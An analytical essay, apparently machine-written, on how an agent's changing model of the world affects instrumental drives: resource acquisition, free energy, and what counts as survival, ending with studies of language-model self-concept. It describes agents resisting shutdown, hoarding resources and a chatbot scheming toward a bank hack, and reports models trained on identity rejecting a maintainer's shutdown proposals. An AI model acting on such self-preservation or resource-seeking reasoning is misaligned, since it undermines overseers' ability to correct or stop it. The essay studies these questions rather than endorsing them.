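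The main result of Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for flexibility and random choice* identifies both the probabilities of the states and the magnitudes of the utilities by combining preferences between menus with the choices people later make from them. If the traveller takes the car on half of all days, the chance of furniture is 1/2, and if on a quarter of them, it is 1/4. But the utilities are still measured on one agent's scale, so they can't be used to tell whether the painter gains more from a second car than the traveller gains from a train.

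Dekel and colleagues propose a measure based on the number of subjective states. It captures how uncertain an agent is about future contingencies, not how much it can do. An agent that knows exactly what it will want has a single subjective state and values each menu only for its best option. A prisoner who doesn't know what they will want for dinner may have many subjective states despite being able to do little.

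An agent in Bostrom's thesis has a settled final goal, but it can still value flexibility because it may not know whether it will need the car or the train to achieve that goal. Its subjective states then come from its uncertainty about the world, and so from its ontology. If a new model removes that uncertainty or adds another, the set of subjective states changes too.

### When a new outcome turns up

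Models of preferences between menus assume that the agent can recognise everything on the menu. An agent whose ontology changes may discover outcomes it had never thought of, which economists call *growing awareness*. The best-known rule for it is from Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). In a follow-up paper, they quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's complaint that, in consumer theory, a complete map of someone's preferences among existing goods reveals nothing about their preferences once a new good appears.

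In their model, a state specifies what every available act would lead to. Suppose the robot's workshop has one lever, and the robot thinks that pulling it will either light a lamp or do nothing. There are then two states. If the robot discovers that the lever could also sound an alarm, this adds a third state. If it instead discovers a second lever with the same two possible results, each of the original states splits in two according to what the second lever would do, which makes four.

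Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out some states and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Karni and Vierø's rule works in the other direction. When new states appear, any two old states s and t keep their relative probabilities:

p_new(s) / p_new(t) = p_old(s) / p_old(t).

Suppose the robot gave a probability of 2/3 to the lamp and 1/3 to nothing happening. After learning about the alarm, it has to keep this two-to-one ratio, but it can choose how much probability to give the alarm.

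| Beliefs about the lever | Lamp | Nothing | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 2/3 | 1/3 | not considered |
| After, if the alarm seems unlikely | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After, if the alarm seems likely | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the robot discovers a second lever instead, each old probability now applies to a group of states. The two states in which the first lever lights the lamp have a total probability of 2/3, and the other two have 1/3. The rule doesn't determine how the robot divides each total, so it could be sure that the second lever works or sure that it doesn't. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out this gap and adds an assumption about acts that further restricts the new probabilities.

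Karni and Vierø also hold the agent's attitudes to risk constant. Their axiom of *invariant risk preferences* requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way whatever set of acts it is considering. Suppose the robot values the lamp at 1 and nothing at 0, and is indifferent between a candle and a lottery with equal chances of the lamp and nothing. The candle is then worth 1/2. After the robot discovers the alarm, it should still be indifferent between the candle and that lottery.

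But neither condition fixes the value of the alarm, and that value can reverse the robot's decision. Before the discovery, pulling the lever had an expected value of 2/3, which was better than lighting the candle. If the alarm has a probability of 0.1 and a value of u, pulling the lever is now worth 0.6 + 0.1u, so it beats the candle only if u is more than −1. If the alarm has a probability of 0.4, pulling is worth 0.4 + 0.4u, and u has to be more than 1/4. The robot can follow the rule perfectly and still not know whether to pull the lever, because its old preferences didn't cover alarms. Any measure of its options has the same problem, because being able to sound the alarm improves the robot's position only if it might want to sound it.

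An agent can also discover that an old possibility was never real. The robot might learn that the lever sets off the alarm whenever it fails to light the lamp, so "nothing" can't happen. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, extended the result to cases in which new outcomes reduce the probability of some old states to zero. This brings the theory closer to ontology changes in which old terms drop out, as phlogiston did. But if no old state survives, there are no old probability ratios to preserve.

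Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is compelling under its advocates' assumptions, but use informal counterexamples to argue that rationality does not always require it. Suppose, in a case of this sort, that a detective finds muddy footprints after a theft. She suspects the gardener four times as strongly as the cook, because the gardener has muddy boots. It then occurs to her that a plumber might have called that day and left the footprints, which would then be unrelated to the theft. The gardener and the cook were both suspects already, but she now has less reason to suspect the gardener more than the cook, so the ratio of four to one should fall.

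Someone could defend the rule by applying it to more detailed possibilities, such as "the gardener did it and left the footprints". Those may keep their relative probabilities even if the totals for each suspect don't. But then the detective has to decide which of her old beliefs to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness blurs the boundary between old and new commitments, so there is no general notion of a conservative change. De Blanc's agent had the same problem with its goal in the corridor.

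De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesianism against the claim that it can't handle new possibilities. On her view, awareness growth is refinement, in which the subject learns to distinguish possibilities it had lumped together. The robot might have started with probabilities of 0.6 for the lamp, 0.3 for nothing and 0.1 for "something else". The alarm is then part of "something else", and discovering it splits an old state instead of adding a new one. This makes it easier to carry probabilities over, because the original ones already covered the alarm. But the robot also needed a value for "something else" to compare the lever with the candle, and that value gives little guidance about how much it should mind an alarm.

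## Does a resource remain a resource under a new theory of the world?

The robot couldn't decide whether to pull the lever until it had a value for the alarm, and its old preferences didn't supply one. Timber or fuel may seem easier to value after a discovery, because an agent wants them only for what they help it do. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) formalizes this idea and proves that, under certain conditions, an agent will take resources from parts of the world it doesn't care about.

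Their universe has a finite number of regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent divides resources from a pool among the regions and chooses an action for each region. The resources it puts in a region determine which actions it can take there. One rule gives the region's next state, and another gives the resources the agent gets back, since an action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. Anything the agent doesn't allocate stays in the pool. Its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and it follows a plan that maximizes this sum.

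Suppose the robot cares about its workshop but not about the wood behind the house. If it takes a saw from the pool, fells a tree and returns the saw, it has everything it had before plus some timber. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a *cheap lunch*. A *free lunch* doesn't need the saw. If some optimal plan leaves the saw free for long enough, at least one optimal plan takes timber from the wood. If the timber is useless, leaving the trees alone may be just as good. But if the timber allows a better result in the workshop than the robot could get without it, every optimal plan takes something from the wood.

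This may hold even if the robot cares a little about the wood. Suppose the workshop is worth 10 to the robot without the timber and 14 with it. If the best and worst states of the wood differ in value by only 3, the robot will still take something from it, because 14 is more than 10 + 3. If they differ by 5, the theorem no longer implies that it will.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. An agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into an X, meaning disorder. It can spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with six 0s and not about another region with four bits. It will burn all four bits in the second region and use the energy to flip four of the 0s in the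 first. It will then burn one of the two remaining 0s to flip the other, which gives it five 1s.

### What the list of resources leaves out

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that people who find Omohundro's arguments obvious will find the theorems trivial. Most of the work is in the set-up, which includes a fixed list of regions, the states each can be in, a fixed list of possible resources, and rules for how everything changes. They grant that real physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. They also say that assuming an agent can maximise expected utility is close to assuming that it is omniscient and knows the laws of physics. Such an agent would never need to change its ontology.

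Suppose a new description treats the wood and the workshop as a single region, "the property". The robot cares about the property, so the theorem about regions it doesn't care about no longer applies. The robot will still cut down trees, since nothing in the world has changed, but we can no longer derive this from the theorem.

New knowledge can also show that the model's assumptions are false. The model assumes that regions affect each other only through the pool of resources. An agent that burns coal from a region it doesn't care about may later learn that the smoke changes the climate in a region it does care about. The model also assumes that unallocated resources do no harm, so having more of them is never worse. But storing too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, and an agent that knew uranium only as a heavy metal would have no reason to limit its stock.

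The theorem holds for any list of resources. If an agent replaces its theory, it can write a new list with new rules, and the result applies again. But the new list may not include what the agent has been collecting. The model can represent some learning, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow techniques to count as resources. For example, a smelting method could let an agent turn ore into metal. But the method has to be on the list from the start, even if the agent doesn't have it yet.

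### Uranium before and after 1938

The economist Erich Zimmermann argued in *World Resources and Industries* (1933) that "resource" refers to a function, not a kind of substance. On his view, things become resources when people know how to use them and want what they provide, so the stock of resources can grow or shrink while the contents of the earth stay the same.

Uranium became more valuable as scientists learned more about it. Martin Klaproth identified it in 1789, and for well over a century its main uses were minor ones, such as colouring glass and pottery. The ore also contained elements that nobody knew about, including radium, which Marie and Pierre Curie extracted around 1900 from the residues left after a mine had removed the uranium. In late 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Four years later, physicists in Chicago had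 a working reactor, and governments were competing for uranium.

Someone listing resources for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model in 1930 could have included uranium as a pigment, but not "uranium plus a reactor design" as a source of energy, because nuclear fission had not been discovered. An agent acting optimally under the model would have collected only as much uranium as it wanted for yellow glass. The mine residues are like the Xs in the Bit Universe, except that the rules of the Bit Universe guarantee that nobody will ever find a use for an X.

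Most discoveries don't take away a resource's old uses, however. Coal kept people warm both when chemists explained burning by phlogiston and when they explained it by oxygen, because knowing how to get heat from coal didn't depend on the theory. De Blanc's physicists could keep their thermometers for a similar reason. So an agent that changes its ontology can usually expect its resources to keep their old uses. It has less reason to assume that it has already identified the things that will be worth most, or that what it throws away is waste.

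The model also has a counterpart to Zimmermann's other condition, wants. The theorem requires that the extra resources lead to a better result by the agent's own standards, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose goal has lost its meaning.

### Two kinds of argon

Perhaps every agent needs some resource whatever its theory. The best candidate is free energy, one of the basic resources Omohundro listed, because agents need it to do anything physical. Energy alone is not enough. The sea contains an enormous amount of heat, but a ship can't run on it without something colder to let the heat flow into. For a system at a fixed temperature T, the free energy is

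F = U − TS,

where U is its energy and S is its entropy. The amount by which F falls is the most work one can get from the system while it stays at that temperature.

Jaynes (1992) argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* that free energy depends on how a physical system is described, because entropy does. An experimenter describes a gas by a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature, pressure and volume, and entropy measures how many exact arrangements of the atoms fit that description. Two experimenters who keep track of different quantities can therefore assign different entropies to the same gas without either being wrong.

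Suppose a tank has a partition down the middle, with half a mole of argon on each side at 300 kelvin and the same pressure. If a chemist removes the partition, the two halves mix. Temperature, pressure and energy stay the same, and as far as she can tell, she can restore the original state by putting the partition back. She correctly concludes that mixing didn't change the entropy and that she couldn't have got any work from it.

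Jaynes then imagines that there are two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element, Whifnium, and A1 doesn't. By chance, all the A1 was on the left and all the A2 on the right. A later chemist who knows this will say that mixing increased the entropy by

ΔS = −nR [f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)],

where n is the total number of moles, f is the share of A1, and R is the gas constant, about 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. With one mole in equal shares, this is R ln 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin. Multiplying by the temperature gives about 1,730 joules, which is enough to lift a 70-kilogram person about 2.5 metres.

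She can get half of this work by putting a Whifnium piston next to the partition before she removes it. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it doesn't push the piston. A1 can't get through, so it pushes the piston as it expands to fill the tank. This provides about 865 joules, while heat flows in from the room to keep the gas at 300 kelvin. Jaynes then supposes that chemists discover Whafnium, which lets A1 through and blocks A2. A Whafnium piston moving in the opposite direction provides the other half.

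The entropy formula doesn't include any measure of how different the gases are, so the smallest difference yields as much work as a large one, provided someone has a piston that responds to it.

The earlier chemist had two separate gases that could have done 1,730 joules of work. Even if she collected free energy wherever she found it, she had no reason to keep the partition in place, and removing it wasted work that a later chemist could have extracted. Knowing that there are two kinds of argon wouldn't have helped her without a piston. In Jaynes's story, the new work is available because the experimenter can control a new variable, the position of the piston.

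Free energy therefore handles splitting better than POWER did with a redrawn distribution. In that case, giving three names to one shutdown state made shutdown look better, whereas giving two names to argon doesn't produce any work. The work available depends on what the agent can distinguish and control, much as empowerment depends on the agent's interface. If two descriptions allow an agent to do the same things to the gas, they should give the same figure for how much work it can get.

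Jaynes anticipated the complaint that this makes entropy subjective, and answered that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on what they know about fish. The two chemists also correctly predict the results of every experiment each can do. They clash only if the later one demonstrates her pistons to the earlier one, who sees heat from the room turn entirely into work with no other change, which seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. But someone who discovered that A2 is itself a mixture of two kinds, and who had another new element to separate them, could show the later chemist the same apparent violation.

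Jaynes concludes that a physical system always has more ways to vary than anyone observes or controls. On his reading, the second law means only that nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating the variables they have chosen. If so, free energy is well defined for an agent with a given set of tools, but the agent can never be sure that its figure is final. The elements in Jaynes's example are fictional, though he says the discovery of isotopes came very close to his story.

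McGlynn (2025) defends Jaynes's treatment as logically consistent. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) likewise treats entropy as a measure of ignorance and links information to the work available from mixing gases. In quantum mechanics, however, *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox* (2020) reports that an observer who can't directly distinguish two gases can sometimes still get work by mixing them. So, unlike in Jaynes's classical example, a difference can be useful even to an observer who can't directly detect it.

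### Running the world backwards

Resources are hard to find in a description of the exact position and motion of every atom, though such a description might avoid Jaynes's choice of variables. In classical mechanics, the exact present state determines the past as well as the future, so no information is lost when coal burns. The coal is still there as ash, gas and heat, and someone who knew every detail could in principle calculate what it used to be.

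Ofer used this idea in his discussion with Turner about action logs. He said that a deterministic, time-reversible world already contains a complete log of the agent's actions, because one can infer them from the present state unless different actions cause the same change. If he were right and the agent always had the same number of moves, a heap of coal and a heap of ash would offer the same POWER under independent rewards, as the hall and the cellar did in the house with a log.

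But a log requires more than reversibility. A world is reversible if the present state and the last action together determine the previous state. For a world to contain a log, the present state alone must determine the previous state, so every state the agent can reach must have only one possible predecessor.

Suppose twelve rooms form a ring, and the robot can move one room left or right. Each move is reversible, since a step right undoes a step left. The two moves always lead to different rooms, so Ofer's exception doesn't apply. But the ring has no log, because a robot in room 5 may have come from room 4 by moving right or from room 6 by moving left, and nothing about room 5 shows which.

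No finite world can keep such a log if the agent always has at least two moves that lead to different states. Suppose the agent can reach N states. Each has transitions to at least two different states, so there are at least 2N transitions, all leading to those N states. On average, at least two transitions lead into each state, so at least one state can be reached from two different states. Anyone who finds the world in that state can't tell which of the two states came before it.

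Ofer's finite log avoids this because no moves happen after the log is full. A world with infinitely many states can avoid it too. Even a finite world can keep a record for a while, but one with N states can record at most log₂ N choices between two moves, so a world of 300 on/off switches can record at most 300. A description of every atom on Earth would have room for far more choices than any agent will ever make. Ofer's general claim is false, but his worry about very detailed descriptions remains, because an agent in such a world may never return to exactly the same state.

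Reversibility is a problem for defining resources even without a log. In a finite reversible world, repeating any single move often enough brings the agent back to where it started. Suppose the robot can only stay or move right around the ring. If it goes one room too far, it can get back by making eleven more moves. An agent can therefore undo anything it does. If it cares only about the very long run, the delay doesn't matter, so all the states it can reach have the same POWER.

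The robot's cellar can't be a single state in a reversible world. Pressing "hatch" takes the robot from the hall to the cellar, but it also leaves a robot already in the cellar where it is. Knowing that the robot just pressed "hatch" and is now in the cellar therefore isn't enough to work out where it was before. A reversible theory of the house would have to split the cellar into many states, which might differ in the dust the robot disturbed when it landed. It would also have to include some way out, however long the robot took to find it.

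The gases in Jaynes's tank could also separate without a piston. With five molecules of each kind, all ten will be on their original sides in about one of every thousand observations. With half a mole of each, nobody should expect to see it happen. Jaynes says that spontaneous separation of gases in general is improbable, not impossible. So something can be a resource even if the laws of physics allow it to be replaced, because replacing it would take longer than the agent can wait and because the agent describes the world in terms that don't keep track of every atom.

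### Whether to wait a trillion years

Physicists who accept the same laws can also disagree about what an agent should save. One such dispute began when Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, that nobody has seen any aliens because advanced civilisations are *aestivating*, or sleeping through the summer, until the universe gets colder. They argue that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and that the capacity to process and store information is a good measure of how much value a civilisation can create. On this view, a civilisation should save its energy until each joule can power the most computation.

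The price of computation comes from *Landauer's limit*. Erasing a bit means that two possible memory states become one. The laws of physics don't lose track of the difference, so it has to go into the surroundings as entropy. If the surroundings are at temperature T, this takes at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most of this cost by working reversibly, keeping its intermediate results and then retracing its steps. But it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears memory for reuse.

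The coldest surroundings available nearly everywhere are the radiation left over from the early universe, now at about 2.7 kelvin. At that temperature, a joule is enough for about 4 × 10²² erasures. The radiation cools as the universe expands, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will approach a lowest temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough for 10³⁰ times as many erasures, or about 4 × 10⁵². They conclude that the mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would now.

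They also consider ending the wait when the universe has cooled to 10⁻⁸ kelvin, after about 270 billion years, because quantum effects would then start to limit error correction more than heat does. A joule would still support about 270 million times as much computation as it does today. They think a mature civilisation would lose little by waiting, since it would face few dangers and could switch itself off, so the wait would seem to take no time.

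Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that this counts the wrong resource. An agent needs *negentropy* to erase bits, which is the difference between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. The original argument assumes that the entropy has to go into that radiation, but the universe is full of systems far from equilibrium, and an agent can put the entropy into those.

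Suppose an agent has two metal blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. Each takes one joule to warm by one kelvin. The agent can run an engine on the heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one, use the engine to erase bits, and put the resulting entropy into the cold block. This works until both blocks are at 250 kelvin. The entropy of the blocks has then increased by ln(250² / (400 × 100)), or about 0.45 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase about 4.7 × 10²² bits. The calculation doesn't depend on the temperature of the background radiation, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for it to cool. If the agent instead lets the blocks touch, they still end up at 250 kelvin, but it erases no bits.

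Bennett and colleagues build a small model to show when the original reasoning holds. The model has a memory that fills with random bits, a store of energy that can do work but can't absorb entropy, and a background that gets colder. Waiting is worthwhile in this model because the entropy can only go into the background. They think few real stores of energy are like this, and that treating all of a reservoir's energy as available for work confuses energy with free energy.

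They do find a reason to wait in one situation. A civilisation would first have to control all the matter it could reach, well enough to prevent any wasteful interactions, and then use up all the temperature differences within it. The only remaining difference would be between this matter and the colder background. If the matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the background is at T, the number of bits the civilisation can erase is

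N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

If the matter is at 300 kelvin and the background cools from 3 kelvin to 0.3, a civilisation that waits for the lower temperature can erase about ten times as many bits as one that starts immediately. The one that starts immediately can't make up the difference by continuing as the background cools. If it uses each small drop in temperature as soon as it occurs, the total it gains from these drops shrinks towards zero as they get smaller.

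Even then, a civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as another reservoir. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an additional reason to take control of as much matter as it can, including matter already at equilibrium. The dispute therefore changes the advice about when to use resources, but not the advice to gather them. In Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that running computers slowly saves negentropy, but that this is a reason to start as soon as possible. Aliens would also have to stay active enough to notice and resist attacks.

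Bennett and colleagues seem to be right about the present universe, which is not at equilibrium. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the original argument fairly, but they say this doesn't mean he and his co-authors endorse their model. Bennett's group is less confident about the far future, because their model gives the background unlimited capacity to absorb heat, and they warn that a more realistic one might undermine both the original argument and their reply. *Slysh haloes* (2026) calls the case for waiting disputed, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes objections based on thermodynamics and on what a civilisation gives up by waiting.

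The minimum energy an operation needs also depends on the physics one accepts. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, calculates this minimum for civilisations that radiate their heat into the present sky. He notes that they could use less energy per operation if they had a new place to put entropy or something colder than the sky, such as a black hole. He also lists the physics behind his figures, which includes dark matter "of unknown nature", and says that a discovery could change the minimum. Such a discovery wouldn't change how much energy existing machines use.

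The dependence on description that Jaynes found remains when we count negentropy instead of energy. Bennett and colleagues say that a reservoir's highest possible entropy depends on, among other things, the kinds of particle it contains. A chemist with both pistons can use the negentropy in the two halves of the argon tank to erase about 6 × 10²³ bits, one for each atom, but for a chemist who knows of only one kind of argon, the tank is already at equilibrium and can't be used to erase any.

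## What counts as survival when the agent's account of itself changes?

An agent can be wrong about itself, just as Jaynes's chemist was wrong about argon. It may think it is a particular machine and then learn that it is a program, that a second machine runs the same program, or that someone restarts it every morning. Discoveries like these can change which events would end it, because whether an agent still exists depends on what it is. So even survival depends on the agent's ontology, though it seems to be the most secure of the convergent drives because an agent that no longer exists can't do anything for its goal.

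### Death as a state with no choices

The theorems of Turner and colleagues contain no term for life or death. Shutdown is a state that every action leads back to, so an agent there has only one possible tally of visits to states. Because an MDP needs an action in every state, the agent formally keeps choosing actions after shutdown, but none of them makes any difference. "Death" in this framework therefore means the loss of influence, whatever causes it, and a working robot trapped in a cellar has the same formal description as one that has been shut down.

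The loss also has to be permanent. Turner and colleagues point out that their result about far-sighted agents concerns only the states where those agents stay, so such an agent may still pass through a state it wouldn't settle in, as when a robot pauses in the centre of a room. Shutdown is different only because an agent that enters it can't leave.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off, and a technician always restarts it on the next step. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference in POWER between on and off is at most 0.01. A robot that learns about the technician therefore has much less reason to avoid the switch, although its condition when off has not changed.

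The strongest argument that survival is an ontology-neutral drive is Tarsney's point that a living agent could match a dead agent's lottery by doing nothing. This argument doesn't depend on one reward distribution or on how many states shutdown contains, and it doesn't refer to the agent's body. It also compares the same outcomes on both sides without relabelling them.

Suppose a robot tends a garden that will end up with tomatoes, weeds or bare soil. If a storm destroys the robot, the chances are 20%, 60% and 20%. If the robot survives and does nothing, the chances are the same, but by working it can move ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. The robot does better by surviving, whatever it wants from the garden, unless it doesn't care which outcome it gets.

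The robot should even take risks to survive. If it values tomatoes at 1 and the other outcomes at 0, its survival is worth 0.3 and its destruction 0.2. Suppose it can escape the storm only by a manoeuvre that may leave the garden bare. It should try the manoeuvre if the chance of a bare garden is less than one in three. Tarsney argues more generally that an agent will accept a small enough risk of an outcome it dislikes to reach a position that gives it more power, by interiority, than the alternative.

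He allows that matching death by doing nothing takes "a modicum of idealization". One problem is that other people may react to the robot's absence. Suppose a neighbour would hire a gardener if the robot were gone, which would raise the chance of tomatoes to 60%. Standing idle wouldn't have this effect, because the neighbour can see that the robot is still there. By working, the robot can reach only 30%, so if it wants tomatoes, it does better if the storm destroys it. The possible outcomes haven't changed, but the lotteries available to the living robot no longer include the one that would result from its destruction.

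One could reply that a living robot can usually still destroy itself later. If a day's delay makes no difference to the garden, a robot that survives the storm can still bring about any outcome that its destruction would have, and others too. But this shows only that having the choice is good. A robot that wants tomatoes would survive the storm and dismantle itself the next morning, which isn't what people usually mean by a drive to survive.

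Splitting outcomes creates the other problem, because a detailed enough description always distinguishes being idle from being gone. A robot with goals only about the garden can ignore the difference, but one that wants the house to use as little electricity as possible can't, and its best outcome may be one in which it is gone. The inclusion argument therefore needs an assumption about which differences goals depend on, just as POWER needed one for the action log.

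### A model with no place for the machine

Representing shutdown as a state with no exit requires first deciding which situations count as shutdown. Ofer encountered this problem when he imagined an enormous MDP whose states list the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet. The agent is the sales chatbot from his earlier example, and its actions are the messages it sends. The model has to give the probability of each next state for every action in every state. But the computer that runs the chatbot is also made of atoms on that planet, and Ofer asked what the transitions look like when that computer is down. No program is then choosing messages, but the model still requires a message as the action.

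Ofer avoided the problem by leaving the computer out of the world and letting the chosen text appear "magically" somewhere in it. Turner pointed out that nothing in the world could then expand or restrict what the agent can do, and asked how people could interfere with it and what risks it could face. Ofer gave the example of a chatbot that gets a customer to start a process that hacks a bank, until someone at the bank notices and stops it. Turner asked what it would mean to shut the agent down if new text could still appear. People in this model can stop the chatbot's schemes but not the chatbot itself, so it has no reason to protect itself.

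Ofer also suggested imagining that the robot is in a box and can't influence anything outside it. He thought this would be equivalent to being dead if the box were a small enough part of the world. He is right if the robot's goals ignore what happens in the box. But if every arrangement of the box's contents has its own independent reward, the box is like Thorstad's Dreamland, and the robot may have more POWER inside it than it would if it were free.

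The usual solution is to stipulate that every action has the same effect while the machine is off. Turner was confident that POWER would adapt to appropriate ways of modelling the situation, and it does once someone has listed the states in which the machine is off. A model of atoms, though, does not label these states. The computer might lose half its memory, run the program at a thousandth of its normal speed, or pass the program to another computer before failing. Whether the agent has stopped in these cases depends on whether the agent is the computer, the program or something else.

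Turner's argument that an agent's inputs and outputs determine its MDP is least helpful here, because the inputs and outputs stop at shutdown. When the player dies in Pac-Man, the program playing the game is still running and receives the game-over screen as an input like any other. If someone unplugs the computer, the program receives no further input.

### Successors

An agent that wants to survive only for the sake of its goal has no reason to survive if something else will achieve that goal as well or better. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and alter their own personalities. He suggests that, for some purposes, it might be better to tell such agents apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. Keeping the same goal would then be a key part of surviving. He thinks humans tend to put survival ahead of keeping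 their goals only because survival is usually one of our final goals.

This replaces a question about the agent's body with one about its goal, but an ontology change affects the goal too. Suppose de Blanc's agent builds a successor that knows the corridor has five locations, and gives it the goal of standing in the fourth. We can't tell whether the original thread has continued without knowing whether the new goal faithfully translates the old one.

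An agent may also have reason to give up its final goal. Bostrom suggests that it might adopt a final goal of keeping its commitments so that others will trust it, or delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely to matter. If survival means keeping the same goal, the agent only partly survives such a change, but it makes the change because doing so serves its present goal. Keeping the same goal is therefore another means to the agent's ends.

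### Surviving as two people

Philosophers have asked similar questions about people. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) discusses a case from David Wiggins in which a surgeon divides Parfit's brain and transplants each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and apparent memories. Parfit considers three descriptions of what happens to him:

- He doesn't survive. But he would have survived if the surgeon had transplanted one half successfully and destroyed the other, and he asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
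- He survives as one of the two people. But they are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one of them and not the other.
- He is both of them. But they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so it is hard to deny that they are different people.

Parfit imagines an operation that puts each half of his brain into a different body, producing two people. He concludes that the question of which one he would be need not have an answer, just as the question of whether England was the same nation after 1066 need not have one. Identity is all or nothing and relates one thing to one thing, but what people care about in survival need not have either feature. Parfit argues that his relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. He compares a man who regards the operation as death to a man who regards a drug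 that would double his years of life as death. The only difference, he argues, is that after the operation the extra years run at the same time.

In Parfit's teleportation case, a machine destroys a traveller's body and creates an exact replica elsewhere. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025), which summarises the argument from his book *Reasons and Persons*, notes that the replica may have all the traveller's attributes, yet it remains open whether the traveller still exists. In *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007), Parfit holds that the psychological connections still have the importance people usually give to survival, even if identity fails or is indeterminate.

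People disagree about which connections matter. Parfit (1993) discusses Peter Unger's view that what matters is the continued existence of enough of one's brain to support minimal mental functioning. He argues that even on this view, his relation to each person after the division could contain what matters. But teleportation destroys the brain, so on Unger's view the replica wouldn't be enough. So someone can know every fact about a case and still need to decide what they wanted from survival.

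An agent whose goals are only about the world can often avoid deciding what counts as its survival. If it divides, it can work out what the two resulting agents will do and how good the results will be, without knowing which of them it is. It has to face the question if its goal refers to itself. Suppose a robot wants to be at the right end of the corridor and then divides into two robots, only one of which can fit there. Its goal doesn't determine whether one robot at the right end is success, half a success or failure.

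### A program that finds its copy

Suppose a program controls a sign that can show red, green or blue. Each colour's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and nothing else affects the reward. While the program is running, it can switch to any colour in one step and leave the sign there, so its POWER is 3/4. If its machine stops, the sign keeps its current colour, and the POWER of that state is 1/2.

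The program then learns that a second machine connected to the sign runs an exact copy of it, with the same goal. If the first machine stops, the second will choose the same colour the first would have chosen, so the sign's reward still averages 3/4. Stopping the first machine therefore no longer ends anything that matters to the program's goal.

The power-seeking theorems can represent this only if both machines count as one agent. An MDP fixes the environment's behaviour before anyone draws a goal, but the copy's behaviour depends on the goal drawn. A modeller who counts the copy as part of the environment has to give it some fixed behaviour, such as leaving the sign alone. That modeller then gets a POWER of 1/2 after the first machine stops, whereas one who counts both machines as one agent gets 3/4, even if they know the same facts about the machines.

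The program still has some reason to keep both machines running. Suppose neither can change the sign until tomorrow morning, and each has an independent one in ten chance of breaking down overnight. The sign's reward tomorrow will then average:

| Machines running tonight | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.7475 |
| One | 0.725 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

The program loses 0.225 if its only machine is stopped, but 0.0225 if a copy is running on a second machine. The copy therefore makes the program's reason to keep its own machine running ten times weaker. Starting a third machine before stopping the first would remove that reason altogether.

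### What language models take themselves to be

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, often run as many copies at once, so it isn't obvious what would count as one surviving. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers several candidates for the individual in such a system. It could be the whole model, meaning its architecture and *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. It could be a physical instance, which is a processor running the model at a given time, or a virtual instance, which is roughly one continuing conversation on whatever hardware it uses. The paper also considers two candidates based on the persona, or character, that the model plays, and argues that neither is easy to dismiss.

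*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some models can recognise text they wrote once developers have trained them to act as assistants, but models without this training can't. The paper concludes that the trained models are recognising the Assistant character. This is some evidence that they identify with the character, and it means that a model's ability to recognise its own writing doesn't show that it identifies with its weights or with a running process.

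In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's choices depend on what it takes "I" to refer to. They trained separate versions of five openly available models on each of five accounts of "I": the weights, the running process (the "instance"), the whole family of related models, the goal, or the preferences. The training for each account used 1,200 short questions and answers, which stated what the model was and when it would end but expressed no wishes or value judgments.

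They then gave the models written scenarios, usually 64 times each. In one set, a maintainer proposed to end one of the five things, while the model's work would go on equally well. Compared with the untrained models, each version more often rejected ending whatever it had learned to identify with. The increase was 52 percentage points for the instance, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. When the proposal was to end one of the other things, the rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the training didn't simply make the models more protective.

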